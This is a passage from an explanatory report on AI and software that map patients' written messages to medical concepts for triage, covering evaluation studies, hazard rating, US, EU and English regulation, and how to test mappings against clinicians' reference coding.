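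The chatbot was also too cautious with non-urgent patients. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that it sent none of them to an emergency room, but told 64% to take steps such as booking an appointment when they only needed to rest at home.

Remarks that played down the symptoms shifted the advice toward less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. If 10% of answers had been less urgent without such remarks, that odds ratio would raise the share to about 57%, so it does not mean the shift became 11.7 times as likely. eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports that the remarks came from family or friends and that the effect appeared in borderline cases. A patient's own "probably just heartburn" might have a similar effect, but the study did not test that.

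Two of the failures resemble steps on the heartburn branch. A banner offering a suicide crisis line appeared in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, and more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described how they would harm themselves. In an asthma case, the chatbot mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. More accurate mapping would not have prevented that error, because the chatbot had already picked out the danger signs.

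OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study did not reflect typical health conversations in ChatGPT and was misleading about its real-world performance. It also told Medical Economics that it had designed ChatGPT Health for conversations with follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% comes from four of the 60 cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 versions, and the chatbot under-triaged 33 of the 64 versions. Asthma accounted for 28 of those 33, and a physician who reviewed a sample of answers for the paper did not agree that the asthma patients needed to go to an emergency department immediately. The original instructions also made the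 chatbot choose one of four letters and barred it from asking questions.

The critics then tested six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the cases, varying the wording and the answer format. The table shows the under-triage rate on the four emergency cases.

| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | 20.8% | 50.0% |

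With the patient-style wording, every prose answer that counted as under-triage was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. On the two symptom-only cases, the models typically told the patient to get seen the same day and often added when to go to an emergency department. The experiment can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored, but it shows that the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misses emergencies in use.

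The effect of playing down symptoms is less open to this criticism, because it was measured by comparing answers to the same cases in the same format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found some support for it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of both symptom-only emergency cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only seven versions of the asthma case and nine of the diabetic one, and its answers varied particularly when someone had played down the symptoms.

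They also found that when the models answered patient-style messages in prose, they were right on 85% of cases that included measurements such as test results, but on only 73% of those with symptoms and history alone. This matters for online requests because most messages to a practice contain only symptoms and history.

The critics did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, missed red flags or referrals less often than older models and than physicians writing their own replies. OpenAI ran that evaluation itself, using other conversations, so it does not show how ChatGPT Health would now perform on the original cases.

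People without any tool also misjudge urgency. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of self-triage, in which people or tools decide whether and where to seek care. Overall accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90% for individual symptom apps, from 57.8% to 76% for LLMs, and from 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. It also differed by how urgent the case was:

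| Right level of care | Symptom apps | LLMs | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

These averages combine different studies and cases, so small differences between them mean little. The LLM results also come from older models such as GPT-4. The low self-care figures are clearer and suggest that needless alarm was common, especially with LLMs.

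Of the 19 studies, 17 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one area, and most used invented, clear-cut cases. A clinician who writes a case does much of the work of turning a patient's words into medical terms, so the test probably understates mapping errors. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which an LLM's accuracy dropped sharply when real people supplied the information, partly because the model focused too narrowly on a single term.

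### When staff decide from a patient's words

*Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, a 2024 report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), examined the online forms patients use to contact their doctors. It includes the case of a patient whose skin cancer diagnosis was delayed. The patient had filled in an online request about a worrying skin problem and mentioned a history of skin cancer. A GP phoned and made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate for the type of cancer suspected.

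While waiting, the patient sent a second request. The problem was getting worse, with signs of a more aggressive cancer, but this time the patient did not mention the earlier cancer. Administrative staff marked the request as routine because they assumed the patient was already under follow-up. Two weeks later, a GP suspected aggressive cancer and referred the patient urgently. The patient needed complex surgery.

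Staff made that decision, not software. The second message described warning signs, so a tool that mapped them correctly and had a suitable rule might have moved it up the queue. But even perfect mapping could not have supplied the missing history. The local investigator thought that the form's questions, its links to other records and its place in the practice's routines had all contributed. Anyone approving a mapping tool for triage should therefore ask whether the tool, or the person using it, can see earlier requests and the patient's record.

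GPs told HSSIB that patients may struggle to describe symptoms in writing, leave some out, or give inaccurate answers to get the outcome they want. Free-text forms let people describe what matters to them but may not collect enough detail. Forms with set questions collect more detail but may follow only one symptom, as happens on the heartburn branch.

Human listeners can focus on the wrong complaint too. Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, studied calls to a Danish medical hotline that ended without a visit or appointment, but after which the caller needed an ambulance within two hours and was admitted to hospital. The hotline recorded one 75-year-old woman's problem as abdominal pain when she was having a heart attack. Another older woman compared her severe abdominal pain to kidney stones,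 and the call handler suggested painkillers and rest for a probable stomach infection. When the woman later called for an ambulance, the service classed her problem as chest pain.

The Danish researchers linked such errors to atypical symptoms and poor communication. They did not compare these calls with correctly triaged ones, so the study cannot show how much an unusual description raises the risk of error.

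Incident reports are a poor guide to how often online requests cause harm. HSSIB searched England's national database of serious incidents and found 469 from general practice between 2021 and 2023, of which 18 involved remote care. But staff described actual or potential harm from online tools that they had not always reported. Some of the tools used AI to advise on triage, and staff had a mixed understanding of what it did and how accurate it was. Staff who don't fully understand a tool could easily record a delayed diagnosis without realizing that a wrong mapping caused it.

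### The share due to mapping

Mapping errors can cause the failures in these studies, but how many they cause is largely unknown. A simple formula separates what researchers have measured from what they haven't:

u = m · u₁ + (1 − m) · u₀

Here u is the share of people under-triaged and m is the share of messages with a mapping error. The under-triage rate is u₁ for messages with an error and u₀ for the rest. If the two groups of messages are otherwise alike, mapping errors add m · (u₁ − u₀) to u.

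As an invented example, suppose 10% of messages contain a mapping error (m), and a tool under-triages 30% of those (u₁) and 5% of the others (u₀). Total under-triage (u) is then 7.5%, and mapping errors account for 2.5 percentage points of that, or a third. Whole-system tests estimate u, and tests against clinicians' coding help to estimate m, but few studies try to measure u₁ and u₀ separately.

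Meczner and colleagues come closest to isolating the mapping step. They had groups of three testers enter 114 written cases into a symptom checker made by Healthily, which employed most of the researchers. When testers chose the main complaint themselves, all three received the same triage advice in 48 cases. When the researchers fixed the complaint in advance, all three agreed in 68 cases, and fixing the answers about other symptoms as well raised this only to 73. This suggests that the starting complaint has a large effect on the advice, although the checker's version also changed between rounds. The variation came from testers choosing different complaints, not from software misreading the same words. Agreement between testers also does not mean that the advice was right.

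The researchers then measured how well three checkers recognized different wordings of a complaint. When the tester entered "lower tummy pain", a checker got two points for "lower abdominal pain", one for the broader "abdominal pain", and none for a different symptom. The scores ranged from 52.9% to 68%. Only Healthily's checker interpreted free text, while the other two had the tester search or choose from a menu. The study did not test whether these errors changed the triage advice. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* also lists symptom input as one of the four main areas of criticism of such evaluations.

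*Patient Risk Assessment and Warning Symptom Detection Using Deep Attention-Based Neural Networks* (2018) compares risk classification from the full text of a case with classification from extracted concepts alone. A gap between the two can come from wrong mappings or from details that the concepts leave out. To isolate the effect of wrong mappings, a supplier could run the same patient messages through its tool twice, first with the tool's own mappings and then with clinicians' reference coding. If everything else stayed fixed, any difference in the urgency assigned would come from the mappings.

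## Fixing the intended use, the risks and the legal duties

Developers and users of a mapping tool have to decide what it is for before testing it, because the same error rate can be tolerable in one use and dangerous in another. Suppose a tool misses 5% of mentions of chest tightness. A researcher using it to index forum posts about a drug will undercount the symptom slightly and can allow for that in the analysis. A practice using it to sort requests for care will leave some people with possible heart attacks in the routine queue. The intended use also determines which messages belong in the test and which laws apply.

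### Writing the intended-use statement

An intended-use statement should be specific enough that a reader can tell whether it covers a given message. The table gives two invented examples for the same tool.

| Question | Indexing forum posts for research | Sorting requests at a practice |
|---|---|---|
| Whose text? | Public posts on one drug forum | Requests that registered patients aged 18 or over type into the online form about themselves |
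| Which languages? | English | English; staff handle anything else |
| Which concepts? | Side effects, coded to MedDRA | Symptoms the patient reports and conditions the patient names, coded to SNOMED CT with context labels |
| Who sees the output? | Researchers, as counts | Reception staff and the duty clinician, beside the patient's own words |
| What does it trigger? | Nothing for any individual | A place in the queue and red-flag alerts |
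| What does it exclude? | Any decision about a person | Children, requests written for someone else, automatic replies, and closing a request that nobody has read |

The first two rows matter because accuracy can fall sharply on text that differs from the training data. In *LongBEL*, Remaki, Tannier and Gérardin (2026) trained a mapping model on English research abstracts. It chose the right concept for 79.3% of mentions in other abstracts from the same collection, but for only 25.6% in Spanish clinical reports. A version trained on such reports reached 65.3%. The language, document type and terminology all changed at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, and none of the text was written by patients. Still, a practice whose patients write in Polish or Urdu has no reason to expect the accuracy a supplier reports for English.

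The row on concepts sets how much medical judgment the tool may exercise. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that recognizes "feeling pressure in chest" as equivalent to angina, and presents this as a benefit for patients who don't use standard terms. But pressure in the chest is a symptom and angina is a diagnosis, so software that equates them does more than translate the patient's words. The practice's statement rules this out by limiting the tool to symptoms the patient reports and conditions the patient names.

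The next two rows describe the larger system that the tool is part of. Alamoudi and colleagues separate symptom checkers from decision support for clinicians and from AI triage, which recommends a level of urgency or a route to care, with or without a clinician's involvement. The same mapping step could be part of any of them. If a practice starts with codes that only clinicians see and later lets those codes trigger automatic replies, it has changed the intended use and needs a new assessment, even if the software hasn't changed. Pressure of work could plausibly lead a practice to do this, as online requests to practices in England rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025.

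Tools built on LLMs can also drift because the supplier changes them. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarizes the FDA's concern that open-ended inputs and changes to the underlying model or its prompts make it harder to confine a product to its intended use. The intended-use statement should therefore name the versions of the model, prompt and terminology that the approval covers.

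### Rating the risks

*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), offers a method for the next step. Its working group, which drew on regulators, drug companies and universities, wrote for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects. The main danger there is noticing a problem with a drug too late. A practice can borrow the method but has to work out the consequences for its own patients, because a delay of hours can harm one of them.

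CIOMS asks organizations to consider the technology, the context of use, how likely an error is, how easy it would be to detect, and how much harm it could do. It urges particular caution with generative AI, which can give different outputs for the same input and can produce errors so convincing that the people checking them miss them.

The report also describes a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scheme for AI used in decisions about medicines. The scheme rates the model's influence, meaning how much its output counts relative to other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. Risk rises with either rating. A mapping tool has little influence if a clinician reads every message in full within the hour, although a wrong decision could still be fatal. If the codes alone set the order of the queue, both ratings are high. A practice can therefore lower its risk by giving the same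 tool less influence.

This hazard table applies these ideas to individual errors in mapping the earlier message about a tight chest. The ratings are illustrative, and test results should replace the guesses about likelihood.

| Error | Consequence | Severity | Likelihood | Chance of detection | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misses the tightness and codes only heartburn | A possible heart attack waits in the routine queue | Could be fatal | Medium | Low: the code looks plausible | Search the original message for "chest", separately from the tool |
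| Tool codes only "chest", a body part | Red-flag rule finds no symptom | Could be fatal | Low | Medium: a body part alone looks odd | Send messages with a body part but no symptom to a clinician |
| Tool loses "since last night" | Rule for new symptoms does not fire | Could be fatal | Medium | Low | Ask when the problem began in a separate box |
| Tool invents a code | Red-flag rule has nothing to match | Could be fatal | Very low with look-up | High: software can check | Reject codes missing from the current release and alert staff |
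| Tool gives the father's heart attack to the patient | Needless alarm, then a false history in the record | Moderate | Low | High at first, low once in the record | Have a clinician confirm any history before filing it |
| Tool records sweating as present | Request moves up the queue | Minor | Medium | High: a clinician soon reads it | Show the words behind each label |

Some safety teams turn such ratings into numbers and multiply them:

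risk score = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

With each factor scored from 1 to 5, the missed tightness might score 5 × 2 × 5 = 50. A frequent, hidden error that only misfiles requests for repeat prescriptions might also score 50 (2 × 5 × 5). Only the first error is likely to kill someone, so it makes sense to rank hazards by severity first and use the product to order those of similar severity. CIOMS similarly notes that software looking for duplicate reports in a huge database will miss some with little harm to anyone, whereas late detection of a very serious side effect in a widely used drug is rare but could be disastrous.

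The safeguard in the first row works because it searches the patient's own words and doesn't depend on the mapping, so a wrong code cannot affect it. The search will raise many false alarms. It would also miss a patient who writes "like a belt round my ribs", so it can only back up the tool.

Other safeguards start after something has gone wrong. In CIOMS's example, an algorithm that picks out serious side-effect reports misses some, so staff review every report it marked as non-serious until they understand the fault. A practice would similarly have to read every request in the routine queue, and should know before launch whether it has the staff to do that. CIOMS also wants a written plan to keep work going if the system fails. A small practice might need only a rota of people to read requests in order of arrival.

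### Which uses the law covers

Regulators look mainly at what a manufacturer says its software is for, including in advertising, so the intended-use statement also has legal consequences. The table shows the likely legal position in late 2026, but a supplier's exact claims could change any of these answers.

| Use of the mapping tool | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing forum posts for research | Not a medical device | Not a medical device | Neither device rules nor clinical safety standards apply |
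| Coding side-effect reports for a drug company | Not normally a device; drug-safety rules apply | Not normally a device; drug-safety rules apply | Not normally a device; drug-safety rules apply |
| Showing codes to a clinician beside a non-urgent request | Not a device if it meets four criteria | Probably a device if the codes inform decisions about the patient | Safety standards apply; device status depends on the stated purpose |
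| Sorting requests by clinical urgency | Probably a device | Probably a device, and high-risk under the AI Act | Safety standards apply, and probably device rules |
| Advising patients where to seek care | Device, though the FDA does not enforce its rules for some low-risk software | Device, and probably high-risk under the AI Act | Device rules apply, and safety standards too if the NHS uses it |

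### The United States

Software counts as a medical device in the US if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, gives the agency's current reading of the exclusion. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria come from the statute, and software has to meet all of them:

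1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

A tool that reads only text will usually meet the first two. The third distinguishes software for professionals from software for patients. According to the FDA, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. A symptom checker that maps "tight feeling across my chest" and tells the patient where to go is therefore a device, while software that shows a doctor the same mapping may not be. Other FDA policies, such as *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019),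 also apply to software for patients, and the agency chooses not to enforce device requirements for some lower-risk functions.

The two groups are treated differently because a professional is better placed to spot a bad answer. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* explains that a professional can compare an output with other clinical information, whereas a patient may simply rely on it.

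The fourth criterion is the hardest for triage software to meet. The FDA's position is that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. The agency also warns that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a clinician misses the chest message because a tool mapped it only to heartburn and raised no alert. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. A red-flag alert for chest tightness would be hard to distinguish from such software.

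*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing the FDA held in March, discusses software that assigns people with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway for a professional to review. Giving one specific answer would normally fail the third criterion, but under a policy introduced in January the FDA will not enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In the briefing's second example, the same software handles acute back pain from an injury, so it fails the fourth criterion and remains a device. A practice's inbox contains messages from both kinds of patient, and the tool has to process each message before anyone knows which kind sent it. A supplier would therefore struggle to argue that the tool never supports urgent decisions.

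The rule is somewhat flexible. The officials said that an acute-care setting does not by itself make software a device, that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the fourth criterion, and that software using an LLM can qualify if it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA recommends telling users about missing or unexpected inputs. For a mapping tool, that would mean showing the patient's words beside each code and marking the words it could not map.

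Congress also excluded software for administrative support and for storing, converting or displaying data, among other functions. A tool that separates billing questions from other messages could fit the administrative exclusion. Choosing a medical concept requires interpretation, so I would not approve a triage tool if the supplier argued that turning words into codes only converts data.

More specific rules for LLMs may follow. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency is considering rating such devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The agency also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes information for patients less of an instruction, which matters for symptom checkers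 because many include a line like this. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. The discussion paper creates no new duties, and Mondaq expects formal guidance later, so the January document still applies.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. It sorts devices into four risk classes, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). Under Rule 11, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious decline in health (IIb) or death or irreversible harm (III). From class IIa upward, an independent body has to assess the device before it is sold.

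A literal reading of Rule 11 could put a tool that sorts chest symptoms in class III, since a delay can be fatal. EU guidance also considers how much the software's output influences the decision, which may lower the class. The European Commission proposed changes to the device rules, including Rule 11, in December 2025, so a buyer should ask which version of the rules a supplier's certificate is based on.

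The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment, which covers most AI software in class IIa or above. It separately lists AI for triaging patients in emergency healthcare as high-risk. It is less clear whether this includes a family practice's online form, because most requests there are not emergencies.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A supplier whose tool might fit both descriptions would be wise to plan for the earlier date. The delay does not affect the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies.

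Both the supplier of a high-risk system and the organization using it have human-oversight duties. The supplier has to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, while staying alert to automation bias. A screen that shows only "heartburn" would make this hard, because nobody could interpret the code without the patient's message. The organization has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A receptionist who can see the error but is not allowed to move the request up the queue lacks that authority.

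CIOMS lists other duties for high-risk systems, including good-quality data, activity logs and detailed documentation. It recommends that organizations assess systems case by case, with legal advice where needed. This approach suits the coding of side-effect reports, because CIOMS's own principles overlap with the high-risk duties even where the Act may not impose them.

### England

England has two clinical safety standards for health software, both with legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organizations that deploy the software. Each requires a hazard log, a safety case (an argument, based on evidence, that the remaining risks are acceptable), and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The hazard table for the chest message is a small version of a hazard log.

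The standards cover software used in health and care whether or not it is a medical device, so they apply to a mapping tool that only shows codes to a practice's staff. A practice can't rely entirely on the supplier's safety case, because some hazards come from how the practice works, such as how often anyone opens the routine queue.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) separately enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which cover software with a medical purpose. These regulations derive from older EU law that has no equivalent of Rule 11, and much software has fallen into class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. One symptom checker on sale in England may therefore have been assessed independently under EU rules, while another was assessed only by its maker. The MHRA has planned reforms that would move more software into higher classes,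 so a buyer should check a product's current class and who assessed it.

None of this is evidence that a tool works in a practice. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage, 19 of which used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. The other three, in primary care, used written cases or interviews. The studies tested whole triage systems, of which the mapping step was at most one part.

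### What developers advise

Researchers who build mapping tools often add a warning about clinical use. Remaki and colleagues write that theirs should not inform clinical decisions without "validation, monitoring, and appropriate human oversight". They set no minimum accuracy and do not say whose text to use for validation, how often to monitor or what the overseer should check.

The model was tested on mentions that people had already marked, so a buyer should ask for a test that starts from raw messages. The model also uses its earlier mappings in a document to help with later ones, so one wrong mapping can cause others. Reviewers of long messages would do well to check the first mapping of any recurring symptom.

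*From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 46 papers on language software for emergency departments, goes a little further. It calls for clinician oversight, testing on new cases at the site where the software will run, and separate results for different groups of patients, but it sets no pass mark either. Only one of the 46 studies collected its data alongside live care, and none reported routine use in an emergency department.

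Alamoudi and colleagues suggest, as an example, reviewing a triage model if its sensitivity (the share of urgent cases it catches) differs by more than 5% between groups of patients. They don't show that 5% is the right limit, but a practice can test a tool against it.

Whoever approves a tool has to supply the other numbers. For the practice in the chest example, "appropriate human oversight" might become a rule that the duty clinician must read the full text of every request that mentions the chest within 30 minutes, whatever code the tool has given it. An auditor could check the practice's records to see whether that happened.

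## Testing the mappings against clinicians' own coding

To find out how often a mapping tool is right, testers need a *reference coding*, a set of mappings for real messages that clinicians or trained coders agree are right and that they worked out without the tool's help. Comparing the tool's mappings with these tests only the mapping step. It can show that the tool mapped "tight feeling across my chest" to the right concept with the right context label, but not that the patient then got good advice.

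### Choosing the messages

The messages should come from the setting named in the intended-use statement. The practice in the chest example should use a random sample of requests from its own online form over a full year, so that hay fever and winter coughs both appear. Staff should remove names and other identifying details but leave the misspellings. The sample should also include messages with no medical content, such as a change of address, because a tool can wrongly map them to a symptom.

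A random sample will contain few red-flag symptoms. If they make up 2% of mentions, a sample of 2,000 mentions has about 40, which is too few to measure a miss rate well. The practice therefore has to add more, which it could find in old requests from patients who went to hospital as an emergency soon afterwards, or in requests that a clinician moved up the queue. Searching for "chest pain" would mostly find the easy wordings. Using the tool to find extra cases would be worse, because it would miss the ones it can't recognize.

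The added cases make precision look better than it will be in use. Suppose a test set has 300 red-flag mentions and 1,700 others, and the tool catches 285 of the red flags and raises 34 false alarms among the others. Precision is 285 / 319, or 89%. But suppose 10,000 mentions from the practice's ordinary inbox include only 200 red flags. At the same rates, the tool would catch 190 of them and raise 196 false alarms, so about half of its alerts would be wrong. The share of red flags caught is 95% either way, provided the added cases are no easier than ordinary ones. Testers should keep the random sample and the added cases separate, and either calculate precision from the random sample or reweight the results.

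The supplier shouldn't tune the tool on the messages that will be used to test it. Trivedi, Gildersleeve and colleagues (2020) kept tuning and testing separate in *Evaluation of a Concept Mapping Task Using Named Entity Recognition and Normalization*, a small study at a Cambridge hospital. Of 60 clinic letters from five specialties, they used ten to measure agreement between two clinicians, 38 to tune the software, and 12 for the final test.

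### Writing the rules

Two competent clinicians can code the same sentence differently if they have no rules on how much to infer. Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, wrote such rules for diagnoses in hospital outpatient letters. Coders had to use the most specific concept that the text supported. If a letter mentioned inflammatory arthritis and psoriasis, they could not combine them into psoriatic arthritis. "Cataract surgery" counted as a mention of a cataract, but "eye surgery" got no code because it named no disorder.

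The Cambridge rules were stricter about synonyms. "Piles" could map to hemorrhoids, but "good left ventricular function" could not map to "normal left ventricular function", because "good" and "normal" are close in meaning but not the same. Coders also marked each concept as asserted, uncertain or denied, and as current, historical, future or abstract.

Patients' messages need further rules. These are invented examples for the practice's form:

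| Patient's words | Rule | Reference coding |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably just heartburn" | Code a patient's guess, but never as a fact | Heartburn, possible |
| "My dad had a heart attack" | Use the illness plus a label, not a family-history concept | Myocardial infarction, past, father |
| "My chest feels tight" | Accept any of the near-duplicate concepts on an agreed list | Tight chest or a listed equivalent |
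| "Just not right in myself" | Don't force a vague phrase into a specific concept | No code; a person reads it |
| "Sore throat and a bad knee" | Code each complaint separately | Two concepts |

The fourth rule is that a practice should keep vague phrases in the test, with "no code" as the right answer, because a live tool will receive them all the time. Del-Pinto and colleagues dropped 27 of 130 lines from their reference because the lines named no diagnosis or were too vague to code, which was reasonable in a study of how people code diagnoses.

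### Coding twice and settling disagreements

Two clinicians then code every message without seeing each other's answers or the tool's. If they see the tool's suggestions first, they may accept some that they would never have chosen, which would inflate the tool's measured accuracy. A third clinician settles the disagreements. The practice should keep both original codings, because it can't measure agreement from the settled version. Where all three still disagree, the reference should be a list of acceptable answers.

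The reference will contain mistakes, and correcting them can introduce a bias. On the 38 tuning letters, the Cambridge software found 19 concepts that the clinicians had missed, and Trivedi and colleagues added these to the reference, bringing it to 691. But a review prompted by the tool's output finds only the omissions that the tool caught, so a symptom missed by both the clinicians and the tool stays out of the reference. A fairer review would also reread a random sample of messages in which the tool and the clinicians agreed.

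### How far coders agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two coders gave the same answer. It can flatter them when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two clinicians judge whether each of 200 mentions is a red flag:

| | Second coder: red flag | Second coder: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: red flag | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First coder: not | 10 | 160 | 170 |
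| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of 200, or 90%. But each coder says "not" 85% of the time, so they would often agree even if they answered at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder calls 15% of mentions red flags, so

pₑ = 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745

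κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

The coders achieved 61% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. More worryingly, the table shows that they agreed on only 20 of the 40 mentions in which at least one of them saw a red flag. Before testing any software, the practice should read the other 20 to find out which rule was missing.

At the same percent agreement, kappa falls as the category of interest gets rarer. If the same coders had agreed on 90 red flags and 90 other mentions, and their 20 disagreements had been split evenly in direction, agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. So a kappa from a test set with many added red flags isn't directly comparable with one from an ordinary inbox.

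Kappa also requires a fixed list of items to judge. When coders find the mentions themselves, no one can count the places that both correctly left unmarked. Trivedi and colleagues therefore treated one clinician's coding as the reference and scored the other's against it, as if scoring a tool. The F1 score was 0.79 overall and 0.95 for disorders. For clinical findings, the group closest to patients' symptoms, it was also 0.79, mainly because one clinician marked findings that the other left out.

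Clinicians disagree about which concept to choose even when the text to be coded is already marked. Del-Pinto and colleagues took 100 letters from the rheumatology clinic at Salford Royal Hospital and extracted 708 lines from their lists of diagnoses. Two practicing rheumatologists coded the lines to SNOMED CT. Both received 291 of the lines, but neither knew which ones they shared. A panel of four rheumatologists, including the original two, then agreed on the reference coding for 102 lines, and an outside physician decided where they could not agree. The researchers ran the same lines through Concept Tagger, commercial software from Intelligent Medical Objects (IMO).

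| Exact match | All lines | One diagnosis | Several diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two clinicians with each other | 73% | 82% | 8% |
| Clinicians with the reference (average) | 78% | 88% | 21% |
| Software with the reference | 62% | 77% | 0% |

The 73% agreement does not need a correction for chance, such as kappa, because two coders choosing from more than 107,000 SNOMED CT findings would almost never pick the same one by chance. The sample had about seven times as many lines with one diagnosis as with several, so the figures for lines with several diagnoses are based on few examples.

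This evidence comes from clinicians' writing. The lines were short and used medical names, and hospital staff had already picked them out of the letters. Patients' messages are more rambling and often mention several complaints, so clinicians coding them may well agree less often. A supplier who reports 95% exact agreement with a clinician on ordinary patient messages should have to explain how it got that figure, since the messages may have been easy or the clinician may have seen the tool's answers.

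The comparison probably favors the clinicians somewhat, because the panel saw the two coders' answers when it settled the reference, and both coders sat on the panel. However, IMO is among the researchers' affiliations, which could favor the software. The panel also rated whether each answer captured what the letter meant. It judged 98% of the clinicians' codings and 88% of the software's good or acceptable, so the software had several times as many unacceptable ones. One note on a heart attack used "RAD" for an artery, and the software added reactive airway disease, a lung condition.

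### Precision, recall and near misses

Once the reference exists, the tester counts how the tool's mappings compare with it. Two measures answer different questions:

precision = correct mappings / all mappings the tool made

recall = correct mappings / all mappings in the reference

Low precision means the tool adds things the patient never said, and low recall means it leaves things out. A wrong concept lowers both. When the Cambridge software mapped "does not drink any alcohol" to alcoholic intoxication, Trivedi and colleagues counted two errors, the false mapping and the missed correct one.

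The tester has to decide whether the context label, which separates asserted concepts from uncertain and denied ones, must also be right. On the 12 test letters, precision was 91% and recall 73% when only the concept counted. When the label counted too, precision dropped to about 80% and recall to 70%. The second pair of figures is the relevant one for a practice that acts on symptoms the patient has now.

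Top-k accuracy is the share of mentions for which the right concept is among the tool's first k suggestions. High top-5 accuracy is useful if a clinician picks from five suggestions, but only top-1 accuracy matters if the software automatically uses its first suggestion. A tool may also decline to map some mentions, which usually raises its measured accuracy, so testers should report how many mentions it passed to a person alongside any accuracy figure.

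A scoring scheme can give a wrong concept partial credit according to how close it is to the right one in the terminology's hierarchy. Del-Pinto and colleagues counted the steps between the tool's concept and the reference concept. When a line had several diagnoses, they matched each code to its nearest counterpart and averaged the distances. For "Left shoulder tendonitis and a fractured clavicle", if a coder gets the fracture right (0 steps) but codes the tendonitis as a disorder of a tendon in the shoulder region (2 steps), the average distance is 1. That looks close, but the panel considered the shoulder code too broad.

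They concluded that distance from the reference is a good low-cost guide to quality, which seems fair for a large research database. Of the codings that the panel rated good, 86% matched the reference exactly. Distance was much less reliable at separating acceptable codings from unacceptable ones. About a third of the codings rated merely acceptable were more than three steps away, while 60% of the unacceptable ones were within three steps. For example, the panel rejected one clinician's coding of "Mild colitis" as a disorder of the colon, although it was only one step from the reference.

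Missing detail matters more when a rule depends on it. Trivedi and colleagues used both strict and relaxed scoring, and the relaxed scoring counted "bleeding" as correct for "blood on toilet paper". A practice might have a red-flag rule for rectal bleeding that "bleeding" alone would not trigger. Partial credit is therefore safe only when both concepts lead to the same action, and a clinician has to review the red-flag concepts and decide which substitutes are harmless.

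### Why overall accuracy misleads

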